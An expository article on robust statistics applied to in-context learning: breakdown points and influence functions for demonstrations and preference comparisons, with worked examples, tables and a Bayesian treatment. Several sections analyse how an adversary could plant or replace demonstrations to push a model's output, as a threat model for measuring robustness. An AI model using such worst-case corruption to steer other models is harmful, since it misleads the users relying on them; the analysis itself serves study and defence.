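# Breakdown points of specifying tasks and preferences from a handful of examples

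## What does it mean for a specification by examples to break down?

A language model is a program that continues text. Users can tell it what task to do by describing the task or by giving examples. Someone who wants short summaries might ask for "about fifty words", or might paste in a few articles, each followed by a suitable summary, then a final article without one. Each article and its summary form a demonstration, which is an input shown with its desired output. The model usually continues the pattern by summarizing the final article in a similar style. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, do not change, and the effect lasts only while the demonstrations stay in the prompt.

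Examples can also be preference comparisons, records of which of two options someone chose. Five comparisons that each favour the shorter of two replies are decent evidence that the person prefers brevity. Both demonstrations and comparisons have the weakness that there are usually very few of them, so if one in a set of five is wrong, a fifth of the evidence is wrong.

Statisticians have studied a version of this problem since the 1960s in robust statistics, the field concerned with how far bad data can distort a conclusion. The influence function describes how much a single example changes the result, and the breakdown point is the smallest share of bad examples that can ruin it. Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in a 1968 thesis and published it in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971). The influence function followed in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in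 Robust Estimation* (1974). Hampel defined the breakdown point for large samples. David Donoho and Peter Huber gave a finite-sample definition in 1983, which is the one to use for a sample of five examples.

### A request as an estimate

Suppose a person wants summaries of a certain length but, instead of stating it, supplies five examples of 48, 50, 51, 49 and 52 words. Any procedure for guessing the intended length from these numbers is what statisticians call an estimator. The mean and the median (the middle value once the numbers are in order) are both estimators, and here both give 50.

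If the last summary has 500 words instead of 52, the mean rises to (48 + 50 + 51 + 49 + 500) / 5 = 139.6, which is far from the length of any of the five examples. The median is still 50.

Nobody programmed a language model to take the mean or median of its demonstrations, but the analogy holds at a coarser level. The model's behaviour depends on the examples, so we can ask how much it changes when one example changes, and measure whether a given model acts more like a mean or a median. A model also has more information than an estimator given five numbers. It has the instruction, if there is one, and whatever regularities about summaries it picked up in training. This extra information matters a good deal to the theory.

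The breakdown point can be applied to five hand-picked examples even though they are not a random sample. As Rousseeuw (1984) points out in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, its finite-sample definition contains no probability distributions. It concerns only the worst effect of replacing some of the examples at hand. The influence function is harder to apply here because its definition starts from a probability distribution.

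### How bad examples get in

The 500-word summary may be an honest but atypical example, if its source was a 300-page inquiry report and the person wanted 500 words for that one. It may be a mistake, if someone pasted the wrong file. Or someone who wants long-winded output may have planted it. An adversary picks the example that will do the most damage, after looking at the others if possible. *Robust estimators*, a section of an online statistics textbook, gives a similar list for data in general: measurement errors, exceptional circumstances, and changes in the process that generates the data. That list omits adversaries, but they belong on it when strangers can edit the text.

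The mean is the same whether the example is a mistake or just atypical, but the right response differs. Ignoring a mistaken example does no harm, whereas ignoring an atypical one discards true information about long documents. The five lengths alone are not enough to tell which case it is.

Someone can contaminate a sample by replacing good examples with bad ones, adding bad ones, or removing good ones. *Inequalities Relating Addition and Replacement Type Finite Sample Breakdown Points* (Serfling, 2009) compares the first two. With $N$ original examples and $k$ bad ones, replacement contaminates a fraction $k/N$ and addition a fraction $k/(N+k)$. The median of $N$ numbers breaks down after $\lfloor (N+1)/2 \rfloor$ replacements (the brackets mean "round down") or $N$ additions. In large samples the two breakdown fractions agree, but with five summaries they are 0.6 for replacement and 0.5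 for addition. The counts differ more, since someone who can edit the prompt needs three bad examples, while someone who can only append to it needs five.

Removing examples never produces an absurd length by itself. As long as one example remains, the mean and the median both stay between 48 and 52, because they cannot leave the range of the remaining examples. But if software trims an overlong prompt and removes three of the five examples, the two that are left offer almost no protection against the next bad one.

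### The pull of one example

To define the influence function, take a distribution $F$ of good examples and mix in a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples that all have the same value $x$. Write $\delta_x$ for the distribution with all its weight on $x$, and $T$ for the estimator. Then

$$\mathrm{IF}(x;T,F)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon\,\delta_x\big)-T(F)}{\varepsilon}.$$

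This is the derivative of the estimate with respect to the fraction $\varepsilon$ of contamination at $x$, taken at $\varepsilon=0$. Suppose the estimate is the mean. If the good examples have mean $\mu$, the mixture has mean $(1-\varepsilon)\mu+\varepsilon x$. Subtracting $\mu$ and dividing by $\varepsilon$ leaves $x-\mu$, so the influence of an example grows in proportion to its distance from $\mu$, without limit.

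The median $m$, by contrast, moves up to the point $t$ where $(1-\varepsilon)F(t)=1/2$ when the contamination lies above it. For small $\varepsilon$, this is a shift of about $\varepsilon/(2f(m))$, where $f(m)$ is the density of good examples at the median. The influence of contamination at $x$ is therefore $1/(2f(m))$ for every $x$ above $m$ and $-1/(2f(m))$ for every $x$ below, no matter how far $x$ is from $m$. Statisticians call this bounded influence.

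With five examples there is no distribution to take a limit over, so one sets $\varepsilon=1/n$ and uses the examples themselves. The derivative becomes an ordinary difference, the sensitivity curve:

$$\mathrm{SC}_n(x)=n\,\big[T(x_1,\dots,x_{n-1},x)-T(x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})\big].$$

The four summaries have 48, 49, 50 and 51 words, so their mean and median are both 49.5. If the fifth has $x$ words, the curve for the mean is the straight line $x-49.5$, which is 2.5 at 52 words and 450.5 at 500. The curve for the median is 2.5 at both lengths and stays between −2.5 and 2.5 for every $x$.

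### How many it takes

The finite-sample breakdown point drops the idea of a small disturbance altogether. Take the sample $X$ of $n$ examples, replace any $m$ of them with anything whatever to get $X'$, and look for the smallest $m$ at which the damage has no limit:

$$\varepsilon^*(T,X)=\min\Big\{\tfrac{m}{n}\;:\;\sup_{X'}\,\lVert T(X')-T(X)\rVert=\infty\Big\}.$$

For the mean, $m=1$ is enough, because a single long enough summary can move the average arbitrarily far, so the breakdown point is $1/n$, or 1/5 here. For the median of five, overwriting one or two examples leaves at least three originals, and the median must stay between the smallest and largest originals, 48 and 52. Overwriting three examples with any value, such as 500, makes that value the median. The median's breakdown point is therefore 3/5, or $\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor/n$ in general.

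Some authors define the breakdown point differently. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, defines it as the largest fraction of bad examples that does no unlimited harm, which is 0 for the mean and 2/5 for the median of five. The two definitions give nearly the same value in a sample of a thousand, but for the median of five one gives 40% and the other 60%. A reader who takes 60% as the fraction the median can tolerate will be badly wrong. The breakdown count avoids this confusion because it is the smallest number of bad examples that breaks the estimate, which is three for the median of five.

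The fraction also misleads when the sample is small. With a single example, the formula gives the median a breakdown point of 1, the highest possible value, even though one bad example is enough to ruin it. The number of bad examples needed to ruin the median, which is one here, is again a clearer measure.

### Two examples cannot outvote one

No estimator in a wide class has a higher breakdown point than the median. The estimates in this class shift with the data, so if every example gets ten words longer, the estimate rises by ten. Statisticians call this property translation equivariance, and the mean and the median both have it. Davies and Gather (2007) state in *The Breakdown Point* that the highest possible breakdown point for this class is $\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor/n$.

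The reason is easiest to see with two examples, one of 50 words and one of 1,050. The true sample may have been (50, 50), with the second example corrupted, or (1,050, 1,050), with the first corrupted. Equivariance requires the estimates for those two clean samples to differ by 1,000 words, but the estimator returns only one number for (50, 1,050), so it must be at least 500 words away from one of the clean estimates. Since the gap between the examples could be any size, the error has no limit. The same argument works for any $n$, with half the examples shifted and half left alone, and the MIT notes give the general proof.

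So with two examples, one bad one is enough to cause breakdown, and the choice of method hardly matters. M-estimators pick the value that minimises a total penalty on the distances to the examples. An exercise in the same notes is to show that for $n=2$ every M-estimator in a large family of robust ones is the average of the two numbers. It takes at least three examples for the good ones to outnumber a bad one.

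If each example has an independent one-in-ten chance of being bad, the binomial formula gives the chance of reaching the breakdown count, and the results look odd.

| Examples | Breakdown count of the mean | Chance of reaching it | Breakdown count of the median | Chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 19% | 1 | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 27% | 2 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 1 | 34% | 2 | 5.2% |
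| 5 | 1 | 41% | 3 | 0.9% |
| 6 | 1 | 47% | 3 | 1.6% |

Adding a second example nearly doubles the chance of breakdown for both the mean and the median. The median is more likely to break down with four examples than with three, because the fourth could also be wrong and the median still tolerates only one bad example. Each added example makes the mean more likely to break down, though averaging more examples still helps against ordinary small noise. Assuming that errors are independent is also optimistic. If one person misunderstood the task and wrote all five demonstrations, the errors occur together and the median can't correct them.

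Screening out the odd example first does not solve the problem either. *Robust estimators* mentions the common rule of flagging anything more than three standard deviations from the mean, and warns that outliers distort both the mean and the standard deviation. With ten or fewer examples, the rule cannot flag anything, because no value in a sample of $n$ can lie more than $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations from the mean, and this limit exceeds 3 only when $n$ is at least 11. In the sample with the 500-word summary, the mean is 139.6 and the standard deviation is about 201, so the summary that is ten times too long is only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, the maximum for a sample of that size.

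The bound applies only to estimators that must shift with the data, though, and an estimator without that constraint can do better. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, note that prior knowledge about the range of possible values is enough to raise the breakdown point to 1. If summaries always run between 20 and 200 words, one can cut every example off at 200 words before averaging the lengths, and no contamination can then send the estimate to infinity.

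That gain is partly real and partly an artifact of the definition. With the cut-off, the 500-word example counts as 200 and the mean comes to 79.6, nearly thirty words too long, so an estimator with a perfect breakdown point is still off by 60%. "Arbitrarily bad" is a sensible test for an unbounded quantity but much less sensible for a bounded one, and a label, a ranking or a text needs its own criterion. The gain is partly real because only outside information can lift an estimator above the majority bound, and a trained language model has plenty of it.

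### Tasks with several unknowns, and leverage

A single number is the easiest thing to specify by example. Most requests have more parts. The right length may depend on the length of the document, so that the task is really a rule such as

$$\text{summary length}=w_1+w_2\times\text{pages},$$

with two unknown weights. A rule for scoring replies might have one weight for brevity, one for formality and one for caution. Fitting such weights to examples is regression, and in regression the examples have to do two jobs: determine the weights and check one another.

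Rousseeuw proved how much this costs. With $p$ unknown weights, no regression-equivariant estimator has a breakdown point above

$$\frac{\lfloor (n-p)/2\rfloor+1}{n}$$

at any sample. Regression equivariance is the natural extension of the earlier condition: if one adds to every output a linear function of its input with weights $v$, the estimated weights shift by $v$. A variant of Rousseeuw's own method reaches the bound when the inputs are in general position, meaning that any $p$ of the examples are enough to fix the weights uniquely. For $p=1$ the formula gives back the bound for a single number.

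The extra examples are needed because a wrong rule can fit some of the clean examples as well as the bad ones. When $p=2$, the rule is a straight line, and someone choosing the bad examples could put them all on a very steep line through one clean example. That line would fit all the bad examples and one clean one perfectly. In general, a wrong rule can fit $p-1$ clean examples along with the $m$ bad ones, so it fits at least as many examples as the correct rule once $m+p-1\ge n-m$. Tolerating $m$ bad examples therefore takes at least $p+2m$ examples.

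With five examples, the best possible breakdown count is 3 for one unknown, 2 for two or three unknowns, and 1 for four or five. A sample with only one more example than unknowns tolerates no errors. A writing style surely has more than four independent features, so by this count, if one of five demonstrations of a style is bad, the other four offer no protection against it. If a model still copes with the bad one, the protection comes from the instruction or from training. The theorem concerns linear rules with numerical outputs, so for a language model it is a guide and not a guarantee. It also does not carry over directly to preference comparisons, where the output is a choice, because Davies and Gather show that the equivariance argument fails for logistic regression, the standard model of yes-or-no outcomes.

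The bound is lower when the inputs are not in general position. *Breakdown Points and Variation Exponents of Robust M-Estimators in Linear Models* (Mizera and Müller, 1999) uses a form of the bound in which the breakdown count is at most $\lfloor (n-q+1)/2\rfloor$, where $q$ is the largest number of inputs that some nonzero choice of weights sends to zero. Suppose four of five demonstrations summarise three-page documents and the fifth summarises a twenty-page one. The weights $w_1=-3$, $w_2=1$ give zero for all four short documents, so $q=4$ and the count is 1. Only the fifth example shows how summary length should change for a longer document, so if it is wrong, nothing else in the prompt can correct it.

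This is an extreme case of leverage, the extra pull an example has because its input is unusual. Leverage can be very strong even when the inputs all differ. If the five summaries of 48, 50, 51, 49 and 52 words belong to documents of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 pages, the least-squares line, which minimises the sum of squared errors, is almost flat, at 0.15 extra words per page. Changing the 52 to 500, as before, raises the slope to about 25 words per page. The fitted length for a twenty-page document rises by 441 words, or 98% of the 448-word error. If the 500-word summary had belonged to the four-page document instead, the fitted length there would have risen by 97 words, or 22% of the error.

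In the leverage case, the bad example also looks fine after the fit. The line misses it by 7 words and misses each of the four good examples by more, up to 40, so someone who removed the worst-fitting example would remove a good one.

An example with an unusual input can be valuable. A twenty-page document with the right summary is the best evidence in the set about how length should scale. According to Blatna's *Robust Regression*, one class of methods has the disadvantage of giving less weight to good and bad leverage points alike. Fragility also depends on whether the inputs can be wrong or only the outputs. Least absolute deviations, the regression counterpart of the median, breaks down with one bad example if the inputs may be corrupt. Mizera and Müller show that if only the outputs may be wrong, its breakdown count depends on how the inputs are spaced. By their formula, the count is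 1 for documents of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 pages, and 2 for documents of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 pages, which is the highest possible for any equivariant method. The choice of documents therefore partly determines how fragile the request will be.

### Bounded influence is not a high breakdown point

Limiting how hard any single example can pull does not guarantee that it takes many bad examples to do serious damage. The influence function is a derivative at the clean sample, so it carries no information about what happens far away. Werner (2021), in *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems*, describes the distinction as one between local and global robustness, where influence concerns an infinitesimal share of bad data while breakdown concerns a considerable share. When the estimate is a single number, though, bounded influence does more or less ensure a high breakdown point. Huber (1984),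 in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that M-estimators with a monotone, bounded pull reach the full breakdown point of one half.

In regression, an estimator can limit the influence of individual examples and still have a low breakdown point. Statisticians in the 1970s developed generalised M-estimators to limit the influence of examples with outlying inputs. Rousseeuw reports that the ones then in use had a breakdown point of at most $1/(p+1)$, where $p$ is the number of weights, which is a third of the data with two weights and a tenth with nine. One estimator from this line of work, the Hampel–Krasker regression estimator, has a breakdown point of 0, according to *Aspects of robust linear regression*.

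Rousseeuw simulated 30 good points scattered closely around the line $y=x+2$ and a cluster of 20 bad points to the right, deliberately setting contamination at 40%, above the one-third limit. Least squares gave a slope of −0.47 instead of the true 1, and its largest errors were again at good points. One ordinary M-estimator and two generalised M-estimators gave almost the same line. Rousseeuw's own proposal, least median of squares, minimises the median squared error rather than the sum of squared errors. It gave a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of 2.09.

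A method can also withstand bad examples yet be very sensitive to a tiny change in one, as the summary lengths show. Applied to a single list of numbers, least median of squares finds the shortest interval that holds more than half of them and takes its midpoint, averaging the midpoints if several intervals tie. For 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52, three intervals of length 2 tie, and the answer is 50. Like the median, the method survives any two bad examples out of five. If 52 becomes 500, for instance, the answer is 49.5. But suppose lengths could be fractional and 52 became 51.99. The shortest interval would then run from 50 to 51.99, and the answer would be 50.995. Changing one example by a hundredth of a word would move the estimate by almost a whole word, while the mean would move by only 0.002.

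The effect gets sharper in larger samples. Rousseeuw notes that the method has no well-defined influence function, and that the peaks in its sensitivity curve become thinner and higher as the sample grows. So a procedure can withstand many coordinated false examples and still react to a trivial edit. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, calls the breakdown point "a very rough notion". Rousseeuw (1984) similarly treats a good breakdown point as closer to a necessary condition for a good method than to a sufficient one.

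## What counts as breakdown when the result is a label, a ranking or a text?

The classical breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad data that can drive an estimate to infinity, but a label can't go to infinity. If a prompt asks for "positive", "neutral" or "negative", the worst possible answer is still one of those three words, and the probability of the right one can't fall below zero. Read literally, the definition implies that such a request can't break down even if every demonstration is wrong.

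Looking at the weights inside a model, which are ordinary unbounded numbers, doesn't rescue the definition. Suppose a program sorts messages into two classes, coded $y=1$ and $y=-1$. It describes each message by features $x$ and takes the sign of $b+\beta\cdot x$. To choose the weights $\beta$, it minimises an average loss $\ell$, which is large when the sign is wrong, plus a penalty $\lambda J(\beta)$ that grows with the weights. This penalty is called regularisation, and it is routine. Setting $b$ and all the weights to zero costs exactly $\ell(0)$, whatever the data are. The weights the program picks can't cost more than that, so

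$$\lambda J(\hat\beta)\le \ell(0).$$

With a squared penalty, the length of $\hat\beta$ is therefore at most $\sqrt{\ell(0)/\lambda}$. For the logistic loss, $\ell(0)=\log 2$, so with $\lambda=0.01$ the limit is about 8.3. This bound does not depend on the examples, so corrupting them can't raise it. Werner proves a lemma of this kind for models that rank items, and Dong and Guo (2020), in *Breakdown point of penalized logistic regression*, conclude that the breakdown point of their penalised estimates is 1. That is the highest possible value, but it shows only that the estimates stay bounded, which is true even of a model fitted entirely to corrupted examples.

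### Classifiers: a turn of ninety degrees

For a classifier, the direction of the weights matters more than their size, because doubling $b$ and every weight leaves every label unchanged. In *Assessing Robustness of Classification Using an Angular Breakdown Point*, Zhao, Yu and Liu (2018) show that one outlier can ruin three standard methods (AdaBoost, logistic regression and the support vector machine) while their weights stay bounded. They drew 100 points around $(1,0)$ for one class and 100 around $(-1,0)$ for the other. The best possible rule, a vertical line between the two clouds, mislabels about 16% of new points. After they replaced one point of the first class with an outlier drawn from around $(-240,0)$, all three methods mislabeled about 45%, which is close to coin-flipping.

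Their angular breakdown point is the smallest fraction of replaced examples that turns the weights at least 90 degrees away from where they should point:

$$\min\Big\{\tfrac{m}{n}:\ \hat\beta(\text{corrupted})\cdot\beta_0\le 0\Big\}.$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the true direction. Since nobody knows it in practice, a second version uses the weights fitted to the clean sample.

For linear classifiers with an unbounded loss, the breakdown point is always $1/n$. An adversary puts one example with label $+1$ at $x=-c\,\beta_0$ and lets $c$ grow. Any weights with $\beta\cdot\beta_0>0$ get this example wrong by an ever larger margin, so their loss grows without limit. The fitted weights therefore end up at 90 degrees or more from $\beta_0$, and the clean examples only affect which of those weights are chosen. If the loss is capped at $C$, the adversary's example can add only a limited amount, and Zhao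 and colleagues prove that a breakdown then takes at least $n\epsilon/(4C)$ bad examples, where $\epsilon$ is how much worse the best broken fit is than the best fit on clean data. This guarantee is weak for small samples. For the sigmoid loss they recommend, $C=1$ and $\epsilon$ can't exceed one half, so the bound can't rise above one bad example until the sample has more than eight examples.

The attack also requires an input that can be moved arbitrarily far away. When features are bounded, as with a Gaussian kernel, even a method with an unbounded loss is harder to break.

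### Rankings: when every sign flips

Weights can point more than 90 degrees away from the true weights and still give the correct ranking, so 90 degrees is the wrong test of breakdown for a ranking. Werner gives an example with three items whose features are $(5,\,0.2)$, $(6,\,0.3)$ and $(1,\,0.1)$. The true weights $(0.1,\,2)$ give scores of 0.9, 1.2 and 0.3. The weights $(0.2,\,-1)$ point about 166 degrees away from them but give scores in the same order, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1. The features have different scales, which affects the angle but not the ranking.

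Werner's alternative is the order-inversal breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad examples that reverses the sign of every nonzero weight. Werner reasons that a reversed ranking is worse than a random one. In an example with one feature, five items and a loss that counts misordered pairs, there are ten pairs. One bad item spoils the four pairs it belongs to and leaves six good ones, so the correct order still has the lower loss. Two bad items spoil seven pairs and leave three, so the reversed order has the lower loss and the breakdown count is 2. The median of five numbers breaks down only at 3. The ranking breaks down sooner because each bad item also spoils comparisons with good items. In large samples the breakdown fraction tends to $1-\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 29%.

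With several features, the criterion can be met even when the ranking is still perfect. Werner says that reversing every sign rules this out, but that isn't true in general. For example, the weights $(1,1)$ score the items $(3,0)$, $(2,2)$ and $(1,4)$ as 3, 4 and 5. The weights $(-2,-0.5)$ reverse both signs but score the items −6, −5 and −4, which puts them in the same order.

For an unbounded loss and five examples, Werner's upper bound is 3 for two features and 4 for three or four, and with five or more features no set of bad examples can force a breakdown. Rousseeuw's bound for regression instead falls from 2 to 1 as the number of unknown weights rises from two to four. More features don't really make a ranking safer. Werner's bound rises because flipping all of the signs is harder than spoiling the estimate, and it gets harder with each sign. A ranking can be useless long before all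 of the signs flip, and for some purposes, such as leaderboards, a swap at the top is enough.

### When the good examples stop mattering

Marc Genton and André Lucas proposed a more general definition in 2003 that uses neither infinity nor angles. As Zhao and colleagues summarise it, an estimator has broken down once the remaining clean observations no longer affect it. This definition works well for a majority vote. If three of five labels are overwritten with "negative", the result is "negative" whatever the other two are. The vote has broken down at three overwritten labels, even though its output is still one of the allowed labels.

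However, clean examples can still influence a result that is already worthless. In the experiment with the outlier at −240, the clean points still affected which bad boundary the three methods chose, so by the Genton–Lucas definition the methods had not broken down, even though their error rate was 45%. The same would presumably happen with a language model, where changing any demonstration is likely to shift the probabilities at least slightly. Under this definition, breakdown means a total loss of control, but users will want to know about problems well before that.

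### Does a breakdown point need equivariance?

Davies and Gather doubt that such extensions are worth much. Their bound of one half for single numbers holds only for equivariant estimators, which shift along with the data. The proof requires a change to the data that, when repeated, moves the estimate arbitrarily far, such as adding ten words to every summary. Swapping "yes" and "no" doesn't work because doing it twice restores the original data. This is why the argument fails for logistic regression, where an estimator that always sets all weights to zero respects every symmetry of the problem and has a breakdown point of 1.

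Davies and Gather go further and say they know of no case without equivariance in which anyone has shown that reasonable estimators must have a breakdown point below 1. A referee suggested estimating a slope when two thirds of the points sit at $x=0$ and carry no information about it. Davies and Gather responded by truncating the least-squares slope at $-n$ and $n$, where $n$ is the number of points. The truncated slope can't go to infinity, and the limits widen as the sample grows, so with good data they eventually have no effect. But one bad point can still move the estimate all the way to $n$.

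In a reply in the same journal, *Discussion of “Breakdown and Groups” by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Hampel (2005) calls the breakdown point "a flexible tool adapted to the requirement of specific problems" and describes equivariance as a convenience that was never part of it. The original definition was written with correlations in mind, which lie between −1 and 1 and have no equivariance. Hampel also objects that real errors often affect a single coordinate, so there is little practical reason to insist on methods that treat all directions alike.

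The breakdown point of a rank correlation can depend on both the measure and the setting. Hampel describes an unpublished 1978 thesis by Yves-Laurent Grize on three such measures. In one setting, Kendall's measure broke down at 0.29, the quadrant measure at 0.25 and Spearman's at 0.21. In other settings, Kendall's and Spearman's both had a breakdown point of 1. Hampel admits he was disappointed at first, because the results lacked the simplicity people then expected of robust statistics.

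For prompts, Hampel's approach is the only one available, since nobody has a useful notion of equivariance for text. But the warning about trivial estimators still applies, because a model that answers "positive" to everything is perfectly robust to bad demonstrations. Lecué and Lerasle (2017), in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, deal with this by requiring good performance instead of equivariance. Their breakdown number is the number of bad points one must add before an estimator misses a stated accuracy at a stated confidence. An estimator that ignores the data usually misses that target even on clean data, so its breakdown number is 0, whereas the classical definition would give it the highest score.

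### A working definition for prompts

*The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) is the closest formal precedent for prompts. It replaces infinity with a distance $\eta$ and defines the breakdown point as the smallest fraction of examples whose replacement can move an estimate by at least $\eta$. It also defines the $m$-sensitivity, the largest shift that $m$ replacements can cause. For the five summaries of 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52 words, one replacement can move the median by 1 word, two can move it by 2, and three can move it without limit. The number of replacements needed to break the median is therefore 1 if the threshold is one word, 2 if it is two words, and 3 if it is larger. For the mean, it is 1 at every threshold.

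The same idea carries over to a prompt with $k$ demonstrations, $D$. Choose a measure $S$ of how well the model does what the user intended, such as its accuracy on a set of test questions or the probability it gives to the answer that follows the intended rule. Choose a threshold $\tau$ below which the result is unacceptable. The breakdown count is then

$$m^*(D)=\min\{m:\ S(D')<\tau\ \text{for some}\ D'\ \text{differing from}\ D\ \text{in at most}\ m\ \text{demonstrations}\}.$$

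Dividing by $k$ gives the breakdown point. This is a working definition, since the literature on language models has no standard one, and two experiments that both report "robustness" may measure quite different things.

If the clean prompt already scores below $\tau$, the count is 0, so a model that answers "positive" to everything isn't counted as robust. If no replacement brings the score below $\tau$, there is no breakdown. The model may be doing the task from the instruction alone, in which case it is robust, but the demonstrations aren't specifying anything. Running the prompt without demonstrations will show whether this is the case.

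The count also depends on what an adversary may change. An adversary who can only mislabel existing inputs has fewer options than one who can insert any text. The model, the instruction and the order of the demonstrations must also stay fixed.

Free text needs one more step because $S$ must be a number. For some requests, a simple measure is enough, such as the length of a summary or the share of replies in the right language. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) takes a more general approach. It compares a model's responses to a question with its responses to paraphrases of that question, and reports a p-value and an effect size for the difference. The effect size is the better choice for a breakdown threshold because, with enough sampled responses, even a trivial change in wording becomes statistically significant. Both numbers measure change, which may not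 be for the worse, so someone still has to decide what counts as bad for the task.

### The same demonstrations, different counts

Suppose five demonstrations teach a model to sort customer messages into "refund", "repair" and "other", and the right label for each of three new messages is "refund". As a toy assumption, replacing a good demonstration with a bad one triples the odds of the adversary's chosen label against each of the other two. Each replacement therefore adds $\log 3\approx 1.1$ to the log-odds, the scale on which independent pieces of evidence add. The model initially gives message A an 80% probability of "refund", 15% of "repair" and 5% of "other". One replacement aimed at "repair" changes the ratio to 80 : 45 : 5, which lowers "refund" to 62%. A second lowers it to 36% and a third to 16%.

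| Message | Refund / repair / other before corruption | Count for refund below 70% | Count for refund losing first place | Count for refund below 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 / 15 / 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 45 / 35 / 20 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 60 / 5 / 35 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

For message A alone, the breakdown count is 1, 2 or 3, depending on the threshold. Messages A and B have the same demonstrations and the same correct answer, but refund leads by much less in B, so one bad demonstration can change B's label. In this toy model, the number of replacements needed to change a message's label is the log odds of refund against the rival label, divided by 1.1 and rounded up.

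Message C shows why the third label matters. The adversary needs three replacements to change the answer if it pushes towards "repair", but only one if it pushes towards "other". After two replacements aimed at "repair", "refund" has dropped to 43% but is still the most likely label, which can't happen with only two labels. So "the probability falls below one half" and "the answer changes" are different criteria here.

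The count therefore depends on the particular set of demonstrations and the query, so a single figure for a model can mislead. The same problem arises even in classical statistics. Davies and Gather use the example of the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that can usually withstand four bad values out of eleven. In their sample, five of the eleven values are 1.3. Changing one more value to 1.3 makes the estimated spread zero, which counts as breakdown for a measure of spread.

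### Worst case and average case

All the definitions so far concern the worst replacement an adversary could find. Most experiments on prompts instead corrupt demonstrations at random, or by a fixed recipe, and report an average, which can be very different from the worst case. In the toy example, one bad demonstration pushing towards "repair" changes the label of message B only, so accuracy over the three messages falls from 100% to 67%. One pushing towards "other" changes the labels of B and C, so accuracy falls to 33%. Choosing between these two demonstrations at random gives an average accuracy of 50%, but an adversary would always choose the second, which gives 33%.

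Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave language models tasks that they could solve only by inferring a rule from the demonstrations, and corrupted one demonstration at a time, position by position. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by 58 in the worst condition. The 58-point drop is itself an average over many test questions, so it isn't a true worst case. By contrast, *From Compression to Expression* (2025) reports that performance hardly changed with up to 40% of the demonstrations wrong. This doesn't establish a breakdown point above 40%, because average performance over noisy prompts can stay high even if a few prompts fail badly, and an adversary would look for those.

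Medical statisticians use a fragility index, the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to differ for a trial's result to gain or lose statistical significance. Alexander, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility measures for typical cases*, describe a simulated trial of 800 people in which changing seven outcomes is enough to reverse the result. But all seven must come from the 15 people in the control group who had the event, under 2% of the participants. Their stochastic version is the smallest $k$ for which more than a chosen share of all groups of $k$ people, by default half, could reverse the result if their outcomes changed. This is a middle ground, because the people are typical but the changes to their outcomes are still the most damaging ones. For a prompt, it would mean picking the positions at random and the bad content adversarially, which seems a fair model of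 an attacker who can't control where a demonstration will end up.

With very few demonstrations, the worst case can sometimes be found by testing every possibility. If an adversary can only change labels, five demonstrations with three possible labels allow just 10 prompts with one wrong label and 40 with two. Running all 50 shows whether the breakdown count is 1, 2 or higher. If the adversary can also write new inputs, there are too many possible prompts to test them all. A successful attack with two bad demonstrations still proves that the count is at most 2, but a failed search is only weak evidence that it is higher.

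## How far should one odd example move a learner that reasons by Bayes' rule?

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine examples with background knowledge about the task. The mean and the median ignore that knowledge. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability for each task the examples might illustrate, and multiplies each one by how probable the examples would be under that task. The rule therefore provides a benchmark for how much an odd example should matter. Some researchers think it also roughly describes what language models do with demonstrations.

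### Inferring the task from the prompt

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that documents are consistent. A page of short biographies, for example, gives a name, nationality and occupation for each person. To predict the next word, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading. The same skill would let it infer a task from demonstrations. If a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", the likely task is to give nationalities, so the model continues with "Polish".

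Write $\theta$ for a possible task, $D$ for the demonstrations, $x$ for the new input and $y$ for the output. The prediction is then

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\sum_\theta p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid x,D),$$

an average over tasks, weighted by the probability of each task given the prompt. Once a single task holds nearly all the probability, the learner behaves as if it had picked that task.

Xie and colleagues consider a simplified world in which a hidden Markov model (a process that moves between hidden states and emits a word from each) generates every document. They prove that predictions approach the best possible as the number of demonstrations grows, even though a string of unrelated demonstrations looks unlike any training document, provided each demonstration carries more information about the task than the error its odd format introduces. Small transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of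 network) trained on such synthetic text did learn in context, and did better with more and longer examples. The theorem assumes that every demonstration comes from the intended task, and it concerns the limit of infinitely many. It doesn't cover five demonstrations with one wrong, but Bayes' rule still determines what an ideal learner would do with them.

### Evidence adds up

Let $A$ be the intended task and $B$ a rival. If the demonstrations $d_1,\dots,d_n$ are independent given the task, Bayes' rule becomes a sum on the log-odds scale:

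$$\log\frac{p(A\mid D)}{p(B\mid D)}=\log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(d_i\mid A)}{p(d_i\mid B)}.$$

Each demonstration adds one term, its log-likelihood ratio, to the log odds. Deleting the demonstration changes the log odds by exactly that term, so the term is its influence. An example's effect on a mean shrinks as the sample grows, but the hundredth demonstration can change the log odds as much as the first. The proof by Xie and colleagues relies on the same sum, plus a limited error for each example, because demonstrations in a prompt aren't quite independent under the training distribution.

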